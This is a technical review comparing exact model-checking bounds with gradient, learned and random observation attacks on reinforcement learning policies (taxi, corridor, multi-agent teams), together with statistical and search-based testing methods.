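The calculation also requires the same prompt to produce the same answer every time. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the random seeds, so their results apply only to those seeds. If the deployed model samples its answers, it is a stochastic policy, and an exact calculation needs the probability of each action. The software they used to run the models did not provide the token probabilities needed to calculate these action probabilities.

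## Exact bounds and gradient attacks measured on the same policies

In a small environment, a model checker can compute both the exact effect of a particular attack and the exact worst case, which shows how much of the possible damage the attack causes. Gross and colleagues, who defined bounded robustness, made this comparison in four environments: the taxi, collision avoidance, the stock market and a smart grid, where a controller sets energy production and must avoid a blackout. They trained the policies with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and ran all calculations on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

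### A gradient attack on a single feature

The standard gradient attack shifts all features at once. Gross and colleagues also devised a narrower version, the property impact attack, which shifts only the feature with the most influence on a chosen event. They find this feature as follows:

1. Build the induced Markov chain with correct observations and compute the nominal probability.
2. Choose one feature. Build the chain again, but in every state shift that feature by ε before querying the policy, in the direction that increases the network's loss.
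3. Compute the probability of the event in the second chain. Its absolute difference from the nominal probability is the property impact of the feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other features, and attack the deployed policy through the one with the largest impact.

The attack gives one fixed reading per state, so the second model is also a Markov chain, and the model checker can compute the property's probability in it without sampling. The property impact is therefore exact for this attack, and the smallest valid α is at least that large.

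Ranking features comes from a 2020 attack by Chan, Wang and Yeung, who ran a policy many times to estimate how much each feature affects its reward. Gross and colleagues compared these estimated rankings with exact ones on a simplified version of Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Each pixel is a feature, and the reward is 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of crossing. Both methods found that the most sensitive pixels lie on the chicken's path. The comparison consists of two similar-looking maps, with no numerical measure of agreement. The exact method also works for events that the reward doesn't single out, such as running out of fuel with a passenger on board.

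### Nine comparisons

The main experiment covers nine combinations of an event and a feature. For each, Gross and colleagues solved the attack MDP to find the worst case over all errors of up to ε in that feature. They then computed the impact of the property impact attack on the same feature, and that of the standard gradient attack on all features with the same ε:

| Event | Feature | ε | Worst case, one feature | Property impact attack | Gradient attack, all features |
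|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: drives forever after one job, with a passenger | *done* | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: the same, without a passenger | *done* | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: empty tank with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: empty tank without a passenger | row | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi: empty tank after visiting the gas station | column | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
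| Taxi: empty tank without visiting the station | column | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | column of one obstacle | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The property impact attack fell short of the worst case in five of the nine rows, achieving 10% to 53% of the possible impact. These figures do not show how often gradient attacks fall short in general, because the researchers selected the combinations themselves.

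The fuel row illustrates a limitation of the gradient attack, which targets only the current decision and so cannot delay its changes until the taxi has picked up a passenger. The taxi must find and pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one on board, so the policy has to work properly for part of the run. The worst-case adversary can leave the fuel reading alone until the pickup, then shift it by one or two units in either direction.

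### An attack that does too much damage

The gradient attack on all features had no impact on three of the taxi events, but the other taxi rows suggest that the policy did not withstand it. With ε = 1, the attack makes the taxi run out of fuel with probability 1 before it finishes its first job, so it can never finish one job and then drive around forever. With ε = 2, the tank always runs empty without a passenger on board, so it can never run empty with one. An engineer who tested only those three events could have called the policy robust against an attack that makes it fail on every run.

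In the stock market, where the gradient attack also had no impact on bankruptcy, the published figures offer no such explanation.

In three rows, the gradient attack on all features had less impact than the attack on one. The first attack has to shift every feature, while a worst-case adversary could shift one and leave the other readings correct.

The two events involving the gas station are less distinct than their descriptions suggest. Gross and colleagues describe the first as driving to the station and running out of fuel afterwards. Their formula is

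((jobs = 0 U station) U (jobs = 0 ∧ ¬station)) U (empty ∧ jobs = 0)

where *station* means x = 1 and y = 2. Before the first job is finished, a taxi anywhere other than the station already satisfies the part before the last U. The formula therefore holds for every run that empties the tank before the first job is finished, even if the taxi never visits the station. The formula for the second event requires x = 1 or y = 2 at all times. This confines the taxi to the row and column that cross at the station, but does not exclude the station itself.

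The results also show that the formulas don't match the descriptions. Under the same gradient attack, the probability is 1.00 both for visiting the station and for avoiding it, which is impossible.

### Impacts above the "optimal" one

For collision and blackout, the gradient attack on all features had slightly more impact than the exact worst case, which Gross and colleagues call the optimal attack impact. This is possible because the exact value is optimal only among attacks on the one named feature, while the gradient attack can alter every feature. A worst case over all features would be at least 0.87 for a collision and 0.98 for a blackout.

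The nominal probabilities for these two rows contain what looks like a misprint. Both the 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference paper give 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout:

| Event | Printed P | Printed Pmax | Pmax − P | Printed impact | P implied by the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | about 0.01 |
| Blackout | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.95 | about 0.02 |

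The printed nominal blackout probability of 0.2 cannot be right, because it can change by at most 0.8 and the gradient attack has an impact of 0.98. If the nominal value were 0.02, the same impact would raise the probability to 1. The collision figures would also fit if the nominal value were correct and Pmax were 0.96, but a zero missing from each nominal value would explain both rows.

The correction makes the policies look better when they are not attacked, but more sensitive to attacks. With a nominal probability of 0.01, one-unit errors in the position of a single obstacle can make a collision 87 times as likely, rather than about nine times. Subtracting the printed values would give α = 0.77 in both cases, which is too small.

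### Run times

The exact calculation was not consistently slower than the attacks. The times in seconds were:

| Environment | Worst case, one feature | Property impact attack | Gradient attack, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, six events | 9 to 30 | 6 to 20 | 6 |
| Collision avoidance | 65 | 213 | 211 |
| Smart grid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock market | 15 | 20 | 4 |

Over all nine rows, the exact calculations took 206 seconds, the property impact attacks 327 and the gradient attacks on all features 253. Collision avoidance accounts for most of the difference. The exact method was probably faster there because it needs only the network's outputs for at most three readings when ε = 1, while a gradient attack has to calculate the network's gradient in each state.

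These models are small. The taxi and stock-market chains have at most 252 states, and the documentation of *COOL-MC* lists induced chains of 1,152 states for the smart grid and 15,133 for collision avoidance on a 5 × 5 grid.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, so that it becomes less sensitive to them. A property impact attack on the feature *done* had raised the taxi's probability of driving around forever with a passenger to 0.19. Gross and colleagues then trained the policy for 5,000 more episodes while attacking this feature. Afterwards the attack on *done* had no impact, but an attack on any one of the other nine features had an impact of 1.

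An impact of 1 proves that no α below 1 is valid for that feature. The impact of 0 on *done* is much weaker evidence, because it was measured with only this attack. Gross and colleagues did not report the exact worst case for *done* after retraining, although calculating it before retraining took 9 seconds.

The other nine values are also ambiguous. Because the impact is an absolute difference, a value of 1 can mean that the event went from impossible to certain, or from certain to impossible. If the retrained taxi always drove around forever even without an attack, an attack on *done* that changed nothing would have an impact of 0, and attacks on other features that stopped this behaviour would have an impact of 1. The paper does not give the nominal probability after retraining, which would settle the question. The experiment also covers only one retrained policy, so it cannot show how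 often adversarial training moves a weakness from one feature to others.

In a 2026 study by Gross, a language model wrote the weights of small networks directly, then corrected them using states with known optimal actions. In one of six runs with a requirement about fuel reserves, this correction raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but made the network violate the requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and after one round of its feedback the language model produced weights that met the requirement again. A robustness bound also needs to be rechecked after retraining, for every feature whose readings may be wrong.

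### Teams of agents

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) applied gradient attacks to teams of agents that share a reward. Each agent has its own network and may observe only part of the state. The program combines the networks' choices in each state into one joint action and builds the induced Markov chain as it does for a single policy.

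The experiments used three environments. In the first, four machines in a factory have to complete two jobs in the right order, within a budget and despite random breakdowns. In the second, three trains have to reach their destinations without colliding. The third is based on the dining philosophers, a standard computer science problem. Three agents sit around a table with a fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. The run ends if two agents reach for the same fork or if one starves.

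| Environment | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, induced chain | Transitions, induced chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 10,331,493 | 2,037,223,057 | 11,629 | 27,157 | 8,440 s |
| Trains | 217 | 31,372 | 11 | 16 | 7 s |
| Three philosophers | 190 | 855 | 7 | 7 | 1 s |

The chain sizes and times are for the probabilities that all jobs are done, that all trains arrive and that the philosophers' run ends. Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full factory model. The calculation was possible for the trained policies because they reach only about one in 890 of the model's states, but it took two hours and 20 minutes, or 0.7 seconds per state.

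The program is slow because it goes through every combination of the agents' actions in each state. The factory has four agents with three actions each, which makes 81 combinations. Each philosopher has two actions, so adding a philosopher doubles the number of combinations. Gross and colleagues could handle up to 18 philosophers, or 262,144 combinations per state, but with 19 the model was too large to load. Storm alone ran out of memory with 11 philosophers.

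### Denoisers with and without an attack

The attack in this study shifts each agent's readings by 0.1, using the gradient of that agent's own network. As a defence, Gross and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of each policy. This is a second neural network, which receives the possibly perturbed observation and tries to reconstruct the original. They computed the probabilities of ten events in four settings, and the attack changed five of them:

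| Event | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: jobs not completed | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Factory: two machines work on the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Factory: budget runs out | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers: run ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the factory and train environments, the denoisers removed the attack's entire effect. In the philosophers environment, they caused failures. The agents never starve or reach for the same fork when there is no attack and no denoiser, but adding the denoisers makes every run end in failure, even if every observation is correct. Testing only under attack would not have revealed this, because those runs fail with or without the denoisers.

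The philosophers' chain shows why the probability can jump from 0 to 1. It has seven states and seven transitions, so each state has exactly one successor and the agents repeat the same cycle forever. If a denoiser changes an action in one of these states, the agents leave the cycle on every run. The denoisers also had little real data to learn from. The training set for the philosophers started with only seven states, and Gross and colleagues added 9,993 examples by shuffling the entries of perturbed observations.

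Rounding would be a much simpler remedy for a shift of 0.1 than a denoiser. All features in the study are whole numbers, so rounding would undo every perturbation below 0.5 and leave correct readings unchanged. The denoisers' success in the factory and train experiments is therefore no evidence that they could correct errors of a whole unit, like those in the taxi experiments. Such an error can produce a reading that would be correct in another state, and a denoiser given only the current reading cannot distinguish the two cases.

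These probabilities come from a single attack, so they are only lower bounds on α, such as 0.096 for the event that the factory's budget runs out. The attack also ignores the denoiser, but an informed adversary could look for readings that mislead both the denoiser and the policy.

A worst-case calculation could cover this adversary by treating the denoiser D and the policy π as a single network. The possible actions in a state are then π(D(o)) for all permitted readings o. If the adversary can perturb each agent's readings separately, it can produce any combination of the agents' possible actions. In the factory, that is still at most 81 choices per state. But false readings can lead the team into states it normally never reaches, so the attack MDP could grow from 11,629 states towards the 10.3 million that Storm could not handle.

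*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a stronger attack on teams, "Max-Cost", which uses a network that predicts the safety cost of the team's joint action. The attack adjusts the compromised agents' readings step by step to raise this predicted cost and leaves the other agents' readings correct. The attack in the denoiser study treats each agent separately and is designed only to disturb its current decision, so the denoisers' results do not cover coordinated attacks like Max-Cost.

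### Replications and later work

Neither study seems to have a published replication. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Gimitest* (2026), both about testing trained policies, cite the taxi experiments as earlier work. Later studies with COOL-MC have mainly examined how policies perform with correct observations and why they choose their actions. These studies cover policies for bridge maintenance, sepsis treatment and, in another paper titled *COOL-MC*, ordering platelets for a blood bank.

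The code for the taxi experiments is public. To repeat them, a researcher has to train new policies, enter their identifiers in a script and run the robustness check. New policies will generally have different weaknesses, so a replication is unlikely to reproduce the published figures exactly, but it can test whether gradient attacks again miss much of the worst case. It could also add attacks that take several gradient steps and try other training methods, since all the policies in both studies were trained with deep Q-learning.

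The original 27 calculations took 13 minutes in total. Repeating them on the same laptop for 20 newly trained sets of policies of similar size would take less than four and a half hours, plus training time.

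## What attacks and sampled tests can and cannot establish

If shifting a policy's observations by at most ε raises its crash probability by 0.2, no α below 0.2 is valid, however the attacker found the shifts. A failed attack doesn't limit how much other attacks could raise the crash probability. Attacks therefore give lower bounds on the smallest valid α, while a safety case needs an upper bound.

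Most testers estimate the damage from simulated runs instead of computing it. The estimate may be off because there were too few runs (sampling error), and the test may leave out the most harmful attack (search error). More runs under the same attack reduce only the sampling error.

### How many runs a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. If the true crash probability under a fixed attack is p, and p̂ is the share of n independent runs that crash, then

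P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For an error of at most t = 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2 · 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The size of the system doesn't appear in the formula, so a robot with a camera needs no more runs than the corridor.

Without a model, the nominal probability must also be estimated by sampling. Estimating the difference between the nominal probability and the probability under attack to within 0.01 takes 36,889 runs with the attack and another 36,889 without it.

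A tester needs fewer runs to put a useful upper limit on the crash probability p if none of them crashes. The probability that none of n runs crashes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/n. So 300 runs without a crash give 95% confidence that p is at most 0.01. For a limit of one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million runs without a crash.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for buyers who can query a vendor's policy but not inspect it. The test uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes from the exact distribution of the number of failures. To show with 90% confidence that at most 5% of episodes fail, a buyer needs 45 episodes if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail.

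These numbers hold only if the buyer fixes them in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes for as long as a pass looks feasible, but a buyer who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass gives the policy many chances to pass by luck. Trying many attacks and reporting the most damaging one creates a similar problem, because an attack may look worst partly by luck. The tester can estimate that attack's effect again from new runs. Alternatively, the tester can use 41,471 runs per attack, which keeps the estimates for 100 attacks all within 0.01 of the true values with 95% confidence.

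Even a correct statistical limit applies only to the disturbance in the test. In one of their environments, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. GS and colleagues ran one policy for 10,000 episodes under each of these disturbances to its observations:

| Disturbance | Size | Failure rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Black-box attack | 0.06 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
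| Uniform noise | 0.05 | 0.252 | 0.262 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.05 | 0.389 | 0.400 |

The policy meets a 5% requirement under the attack but fails it badly under random noise. The paper scales the noise to each feature's range but does not make clear how it scales the attack. If the scales match, an adversary limited to 0.06 could reproduce the uniform noise, so the worst case is at least 0.25. The 10,000 episodes give a precise estimate of the effect of a weak attack.

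### Random and greedy attacks in the corridor

The corridor example shows search error without sampling error, because every probability in it is easy to calculate. The policy selects careful moves at positions 1 and 2 and a fast move at position 3, and the sensor reading can be off by one position.

Suppose that the sensor picks each permitted reading with equal probability. The robot then goes fast at position 2 in a third of runs and at position 3 in half of them. Its crash probability is 1 − 0.99 · 0.9267 · 0.985 = 0.096. A stronger attack changes the action wherever it can:

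| Readings | Crash probability | Lower bound on α |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0395 | 0 |
| Uniformly random | 0.0964 | 0.0569 |
| Chosen to change the action wherever possible | 0.2159 | 0.1764 |
| Worst case | 0.2238 | 0.1843 |

If a vendor falsely claims that α = 0.18, neither attack refutes the claim. The attack that always changes the action fails to refute it because changing the action at position 3 makes the robot safer.

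This attack can fail even against a policy that makes no mistakes. Suppose that in state A the policy picks an action that leads to B, where its next action is perfectly safe. The other action in A causes a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. The other action in B causes a crash with probability 0.9, so an attacker is more likely to cause a crash by waiting until B than by changing the action in A.

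In each state, a greedy attack makes the policy take the action that would have the worst value if all later readings were correct. This finds the worst case in the corridor because it leaves position 3 alone. In the example with A and B, it attacks too early because B looks safe without interference there.

### Adversaries that learn

An attacker trained on whole runs can learn to wait. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated the fixed policy as part of the environment and trained a second network to choose false observations that lower the policy's reward. This network outputs a shift to the observation, and the program clips the result to the permitted range. The attacker doesn't need access to the policy's weights or gradients.

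They compared this adversary with five earlier attacks on simulated robots. The table gives mean rewards over 50 episodes for ordinary policies under some of these attacks:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Best earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
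| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise hardly affected Ant, but the learned adversary made it walk backwards. For a Walker2d policy trained specifically for robustness, the five earlier attacks reduced mean reward by at most 18%, while the learned adversary reduced it by 35%.

Training a network is not guaranteed to find the worst-case adversary, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. They tried hundreds of adversaries against each policy and reported the most damaging.

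Images make the search harder because the adversary must choose thousands of pixel values. A later attack, PA-AD, first learns which action would do the most harm and then searches for an observation that produces it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a version that uses a gradient attack for the second step. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this division makes Atari games manageable. But the gradient attack can miss an observation that would produce the harmful action, whereas the attack MDP includes every possible action.

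Defences that withstand one generation of attacks often fail against the next. Li and colleagues see a guaranteed lower bound on reward as a way to end this cycle of attacks and defences.

### How far learned attacks fall short

Recent experiments show large gaps between attacks with the same ε. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained policies to cross a 5 × 5 square in steps of 0.5. Each step costs 1, gold earns 10, a bomb costs 10, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.25. Ten ordinary policies earned these mean rewards:

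| Test | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| No attack | 4.1 |
| Random noise | 4.3 |
| Gradient attack with 10 steps | 4.1 |
| Best of 32 candidate readings at each step | −20.8 |
| Learned adversary | −18.1 |

The gradient attack changed the action in 28% of the states that the policies visited but did almost no damage. It is designed to make the best action look bad, whatever the replacement does. The search over 32 candidates is cruder, but it picks the reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. Someone who tested these policies only with noise and gradient attacks would have concluded that they were robust.

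The strongest attack can also differ between policies for the same task. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps, all five ordinary policies scored 500 without an attack. Under attack they scored as follows:

| Policy | Random noise | Best of 32 candidates | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 | 287 | 234 |
| 2 | 152 | 259 | 26 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 116 | 62 | 406 |
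| 5 | 471 | 393 | 335 |

Against policy 4, the learned adversary did far less damage than noise. Against policy 3, it never ended an episode during its own training, and Venkatesh and colleagues call such a result "vacuous". An adversary that encountered no failures in training had little to learn from, so its lack of success is weak evidence that the policy is robust. Venkatesh and colleagues had already given the adversary an extra reward for tilting the pole, because one trained only on the game's own reward did even worse against their more cautious policies.

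The largest experiment used a grid with 25 cells, 500 training runs and 21 learned adversaries. Its cautious policy keeps a record of which cells are consistent with its past readings and actions, and picks the action whose worst value over those cells is highest. The policy's mean reward was −159 against adversaries that could not see this record and −435 against adversaries that could. Its mean reward was even lower without any attack, at −687, because the policy was so cautious that most runs reached the limit of 1,000 steps.

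Some of these results prove that the search failed, even though nobody computed the exact worst case. Every adversary could leave the reading unchanged, so an optimal one would never let a policy earn more than it does with correct readings. But 268 of the 500 cautious policies earned less with correct readings than under any of the 21 adversaries, so every adversary missed the worst case for those policies. This happened partly because Venkatesh and colleagues trained the adversaries against three other policies and reused them on these.

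The ordinary policies on this grid have no memory, so an attack MDP for one of them would have at most 25 states and 105 cell-reading pairs. A laptop could solve it almost instantly, and the result would show how much of the possible damage the 21 adversaries achieved.

### Searching for failures

Software testers use a broader set of search methods. *Gimitest* describes search-based testing as a program that looks for situations in which the policy fails, using the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. *FairTest* (2026) lists several tools for trained policies. STARLA combines a genetic algorithm with a model that predicts failures. INDAGO trains its predictor on failures from the policy's training and finds 50% more failures than earlier methods. PRT concentrates on difficult tasks and halves the effort of finding a failure compared with random testing. According to *Failure-Based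 Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which introduces PRT, the method also spreads tests over the rest of the input space in case the hardest tasks expose no failures.

Failure counts can be misleading because the final policy may no longer fail in situations where it failed during training, and a search that starts from known failures may find them again. *DreamTest* (2026) avoids both problems by rerunning each situation with the final policy and counting only new failures.

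Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses disturbances in a simulator, with a reward that favours probable failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites the use of adaptive stress testing on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, where it searched for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision.

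In the corridor with random readings, the most likely failure is that the robot passes position 1, misreads position 2 as 3 and crashes there. This has probability 0.99 · ⅓ · 0.2 = 0.066, which is most of the total failure probability of 0.096. The method would therefore find the same misreading that the worst-case attack uses. However, it finds only one kind of failure under an assumed distribution of errors, so it does not bound what an adversary could do.

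A November 2026 study, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much a search for failures depends on the method used to guide it. The agents share a reward, so their networks should predict similar future rewards. The study's method, DisQ, runs a test only if the agents' predictions for the starting state differ by more than a threshold. This check needs one query per agent and no simulation.

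The experiments covered four environments, with a budget of 1,000 episodes and 25 repetitions per method. A run counts as a failure if its reward is among roughly the lowest 5% for random testing. The table gives the share of executed tests that failed in three of the settings:

| Setting | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
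| Three agents covering landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In the speaker and listener task, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In the task where three agents cover landmarks, DisQ made both methods worse. In the zombie game, 85% of failures occurred without a large disagreement at any step, so they could not have been found by using any threshold on disagreement.

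These percentages do not estimate how often the team would fail in use, because the search selects for bad starting states. The tests also did not include false observations. To test an (ε, α) claim, a search would have to keep the starting state fixed and vary the observations.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates runs of a formal model to estimate the probability that a property holds, along with the likely error. Gros and colleagues adapted it to neural policies in 2022, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). In each state, their program gets an action from the network and then samples the next state from the MDP. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes an early version of the method on a driving task, where a car must reach the goal quickly without hitting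 a wall.

The program never stores the whole state space, so it can handle models too large for an exact calculation, but it still needs a model it can run. Each simulated run needs a definite choice of reading at every step, so the method measures the damage from one adversary at a time and can't maximise over all of them.

Sampling can, however, turn an attack into a reliable lower bound on α. Suppose the corridor is simulated 18,445 times under the attack that always changes the action, and the crash rate is 0.216. With 95% confidence, the true crash probability under this attack is at least 0.206. Subtracting the exact nominal probability of 0.0395 gives a lower bound of 0.166 on α, which refutes a claim of α = 0.15 at that confidence level.

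Model checkers can also help testers choose which states to test. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) uses the highest and lowest probabilities of satisfying a property from each state within n steps. In a state where these are almost equal, a wrong action can have little effect on the probability of satisfying the property.

Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, build the model from test runs. They recorded runs of a robot with noisy distance sensors and sorted every moment into one of five risk levels, from far from any obstacle to a crash. They then counted the moves between levels to get the transition probabilities of a small Markov chain, which they checked with PRISM. The results were stable after about 300 runs.

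A stable result can still be wrong if the chain is too simple. Dong and colleagues model the mission as ending with the same probability at every step, chosen to match the average mission length. If every mission lasted 100 steps with a crash probability of 0.01 per step, the robot would crash with probability 0.63, but this kind of chain would give 0.50. They also didn't calculate confidence intervals. The noise is random and already part of the recorded runs, so the chain contains no choices for an adversary and its results are not worst cases.

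### Using tests and model checking together

Tests can be run on systems that nobody has modelled. Zhang and colleagues needed only a simulator, and GS and colleagues used only the vendor's answers to queries. Tests also include effects that a modeller might leave out. When GS and colleagues delayed each of a simulated car's actions by up to five time steps, a policy that coped with some variation in the physics became unreliable. A robustness bound computed from an MDP in which every action takes effect immediately would not account for this weakness.

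Where a model does exist, an engineer can begin with attacks that take little compute. In the corridor, changing the action wherever possible is enough to rule out α = 0.15 without an exact calculation. Claims that the attack doesn't refute need the model checker, which refutes α = 0.18 and confirms α = 0.19.

Few studies have measured both on the same policies. The clearest case is the set of nine comparisons by Gross and colleagues, where the single-feature attack missed much of the possible damage in five. Venkatesh and colleagues' 25-cell grid would be well suited to repeating the comparison with learned adversaries, which their study did not include.

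After the model checker has confirmed a bound, tests on the real system can check the model behind it. Ordinary runs can miss errors in the model because the worst attack may lead to actions that the policy never takes when its readings are correct. Suppose going fast at position 2 of the real corridor causes a crash with probability 0.3 rather than the model's 0.2. With correct readings the robot is always careful there, so its crash probability is still 0.0395 and no number of ordinary runs would reveal the error.

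The attack that the model checker extracts reveals the mismatch between the model and the real robot. If the engineer feeds the robot the false reading at position 2, the model predicts about 224 crashes in 1,000 runs, but the real robot crashes about 321 times. The true α is 0.2814, well above the confirmed 0.19. To avoid hundreds of damaging crashes, the engineer could run this test with soft obstacles or test only the fast move at position 2, since a few hundred trials of that move are enough to tell a probability of 0.3 from 0.2.
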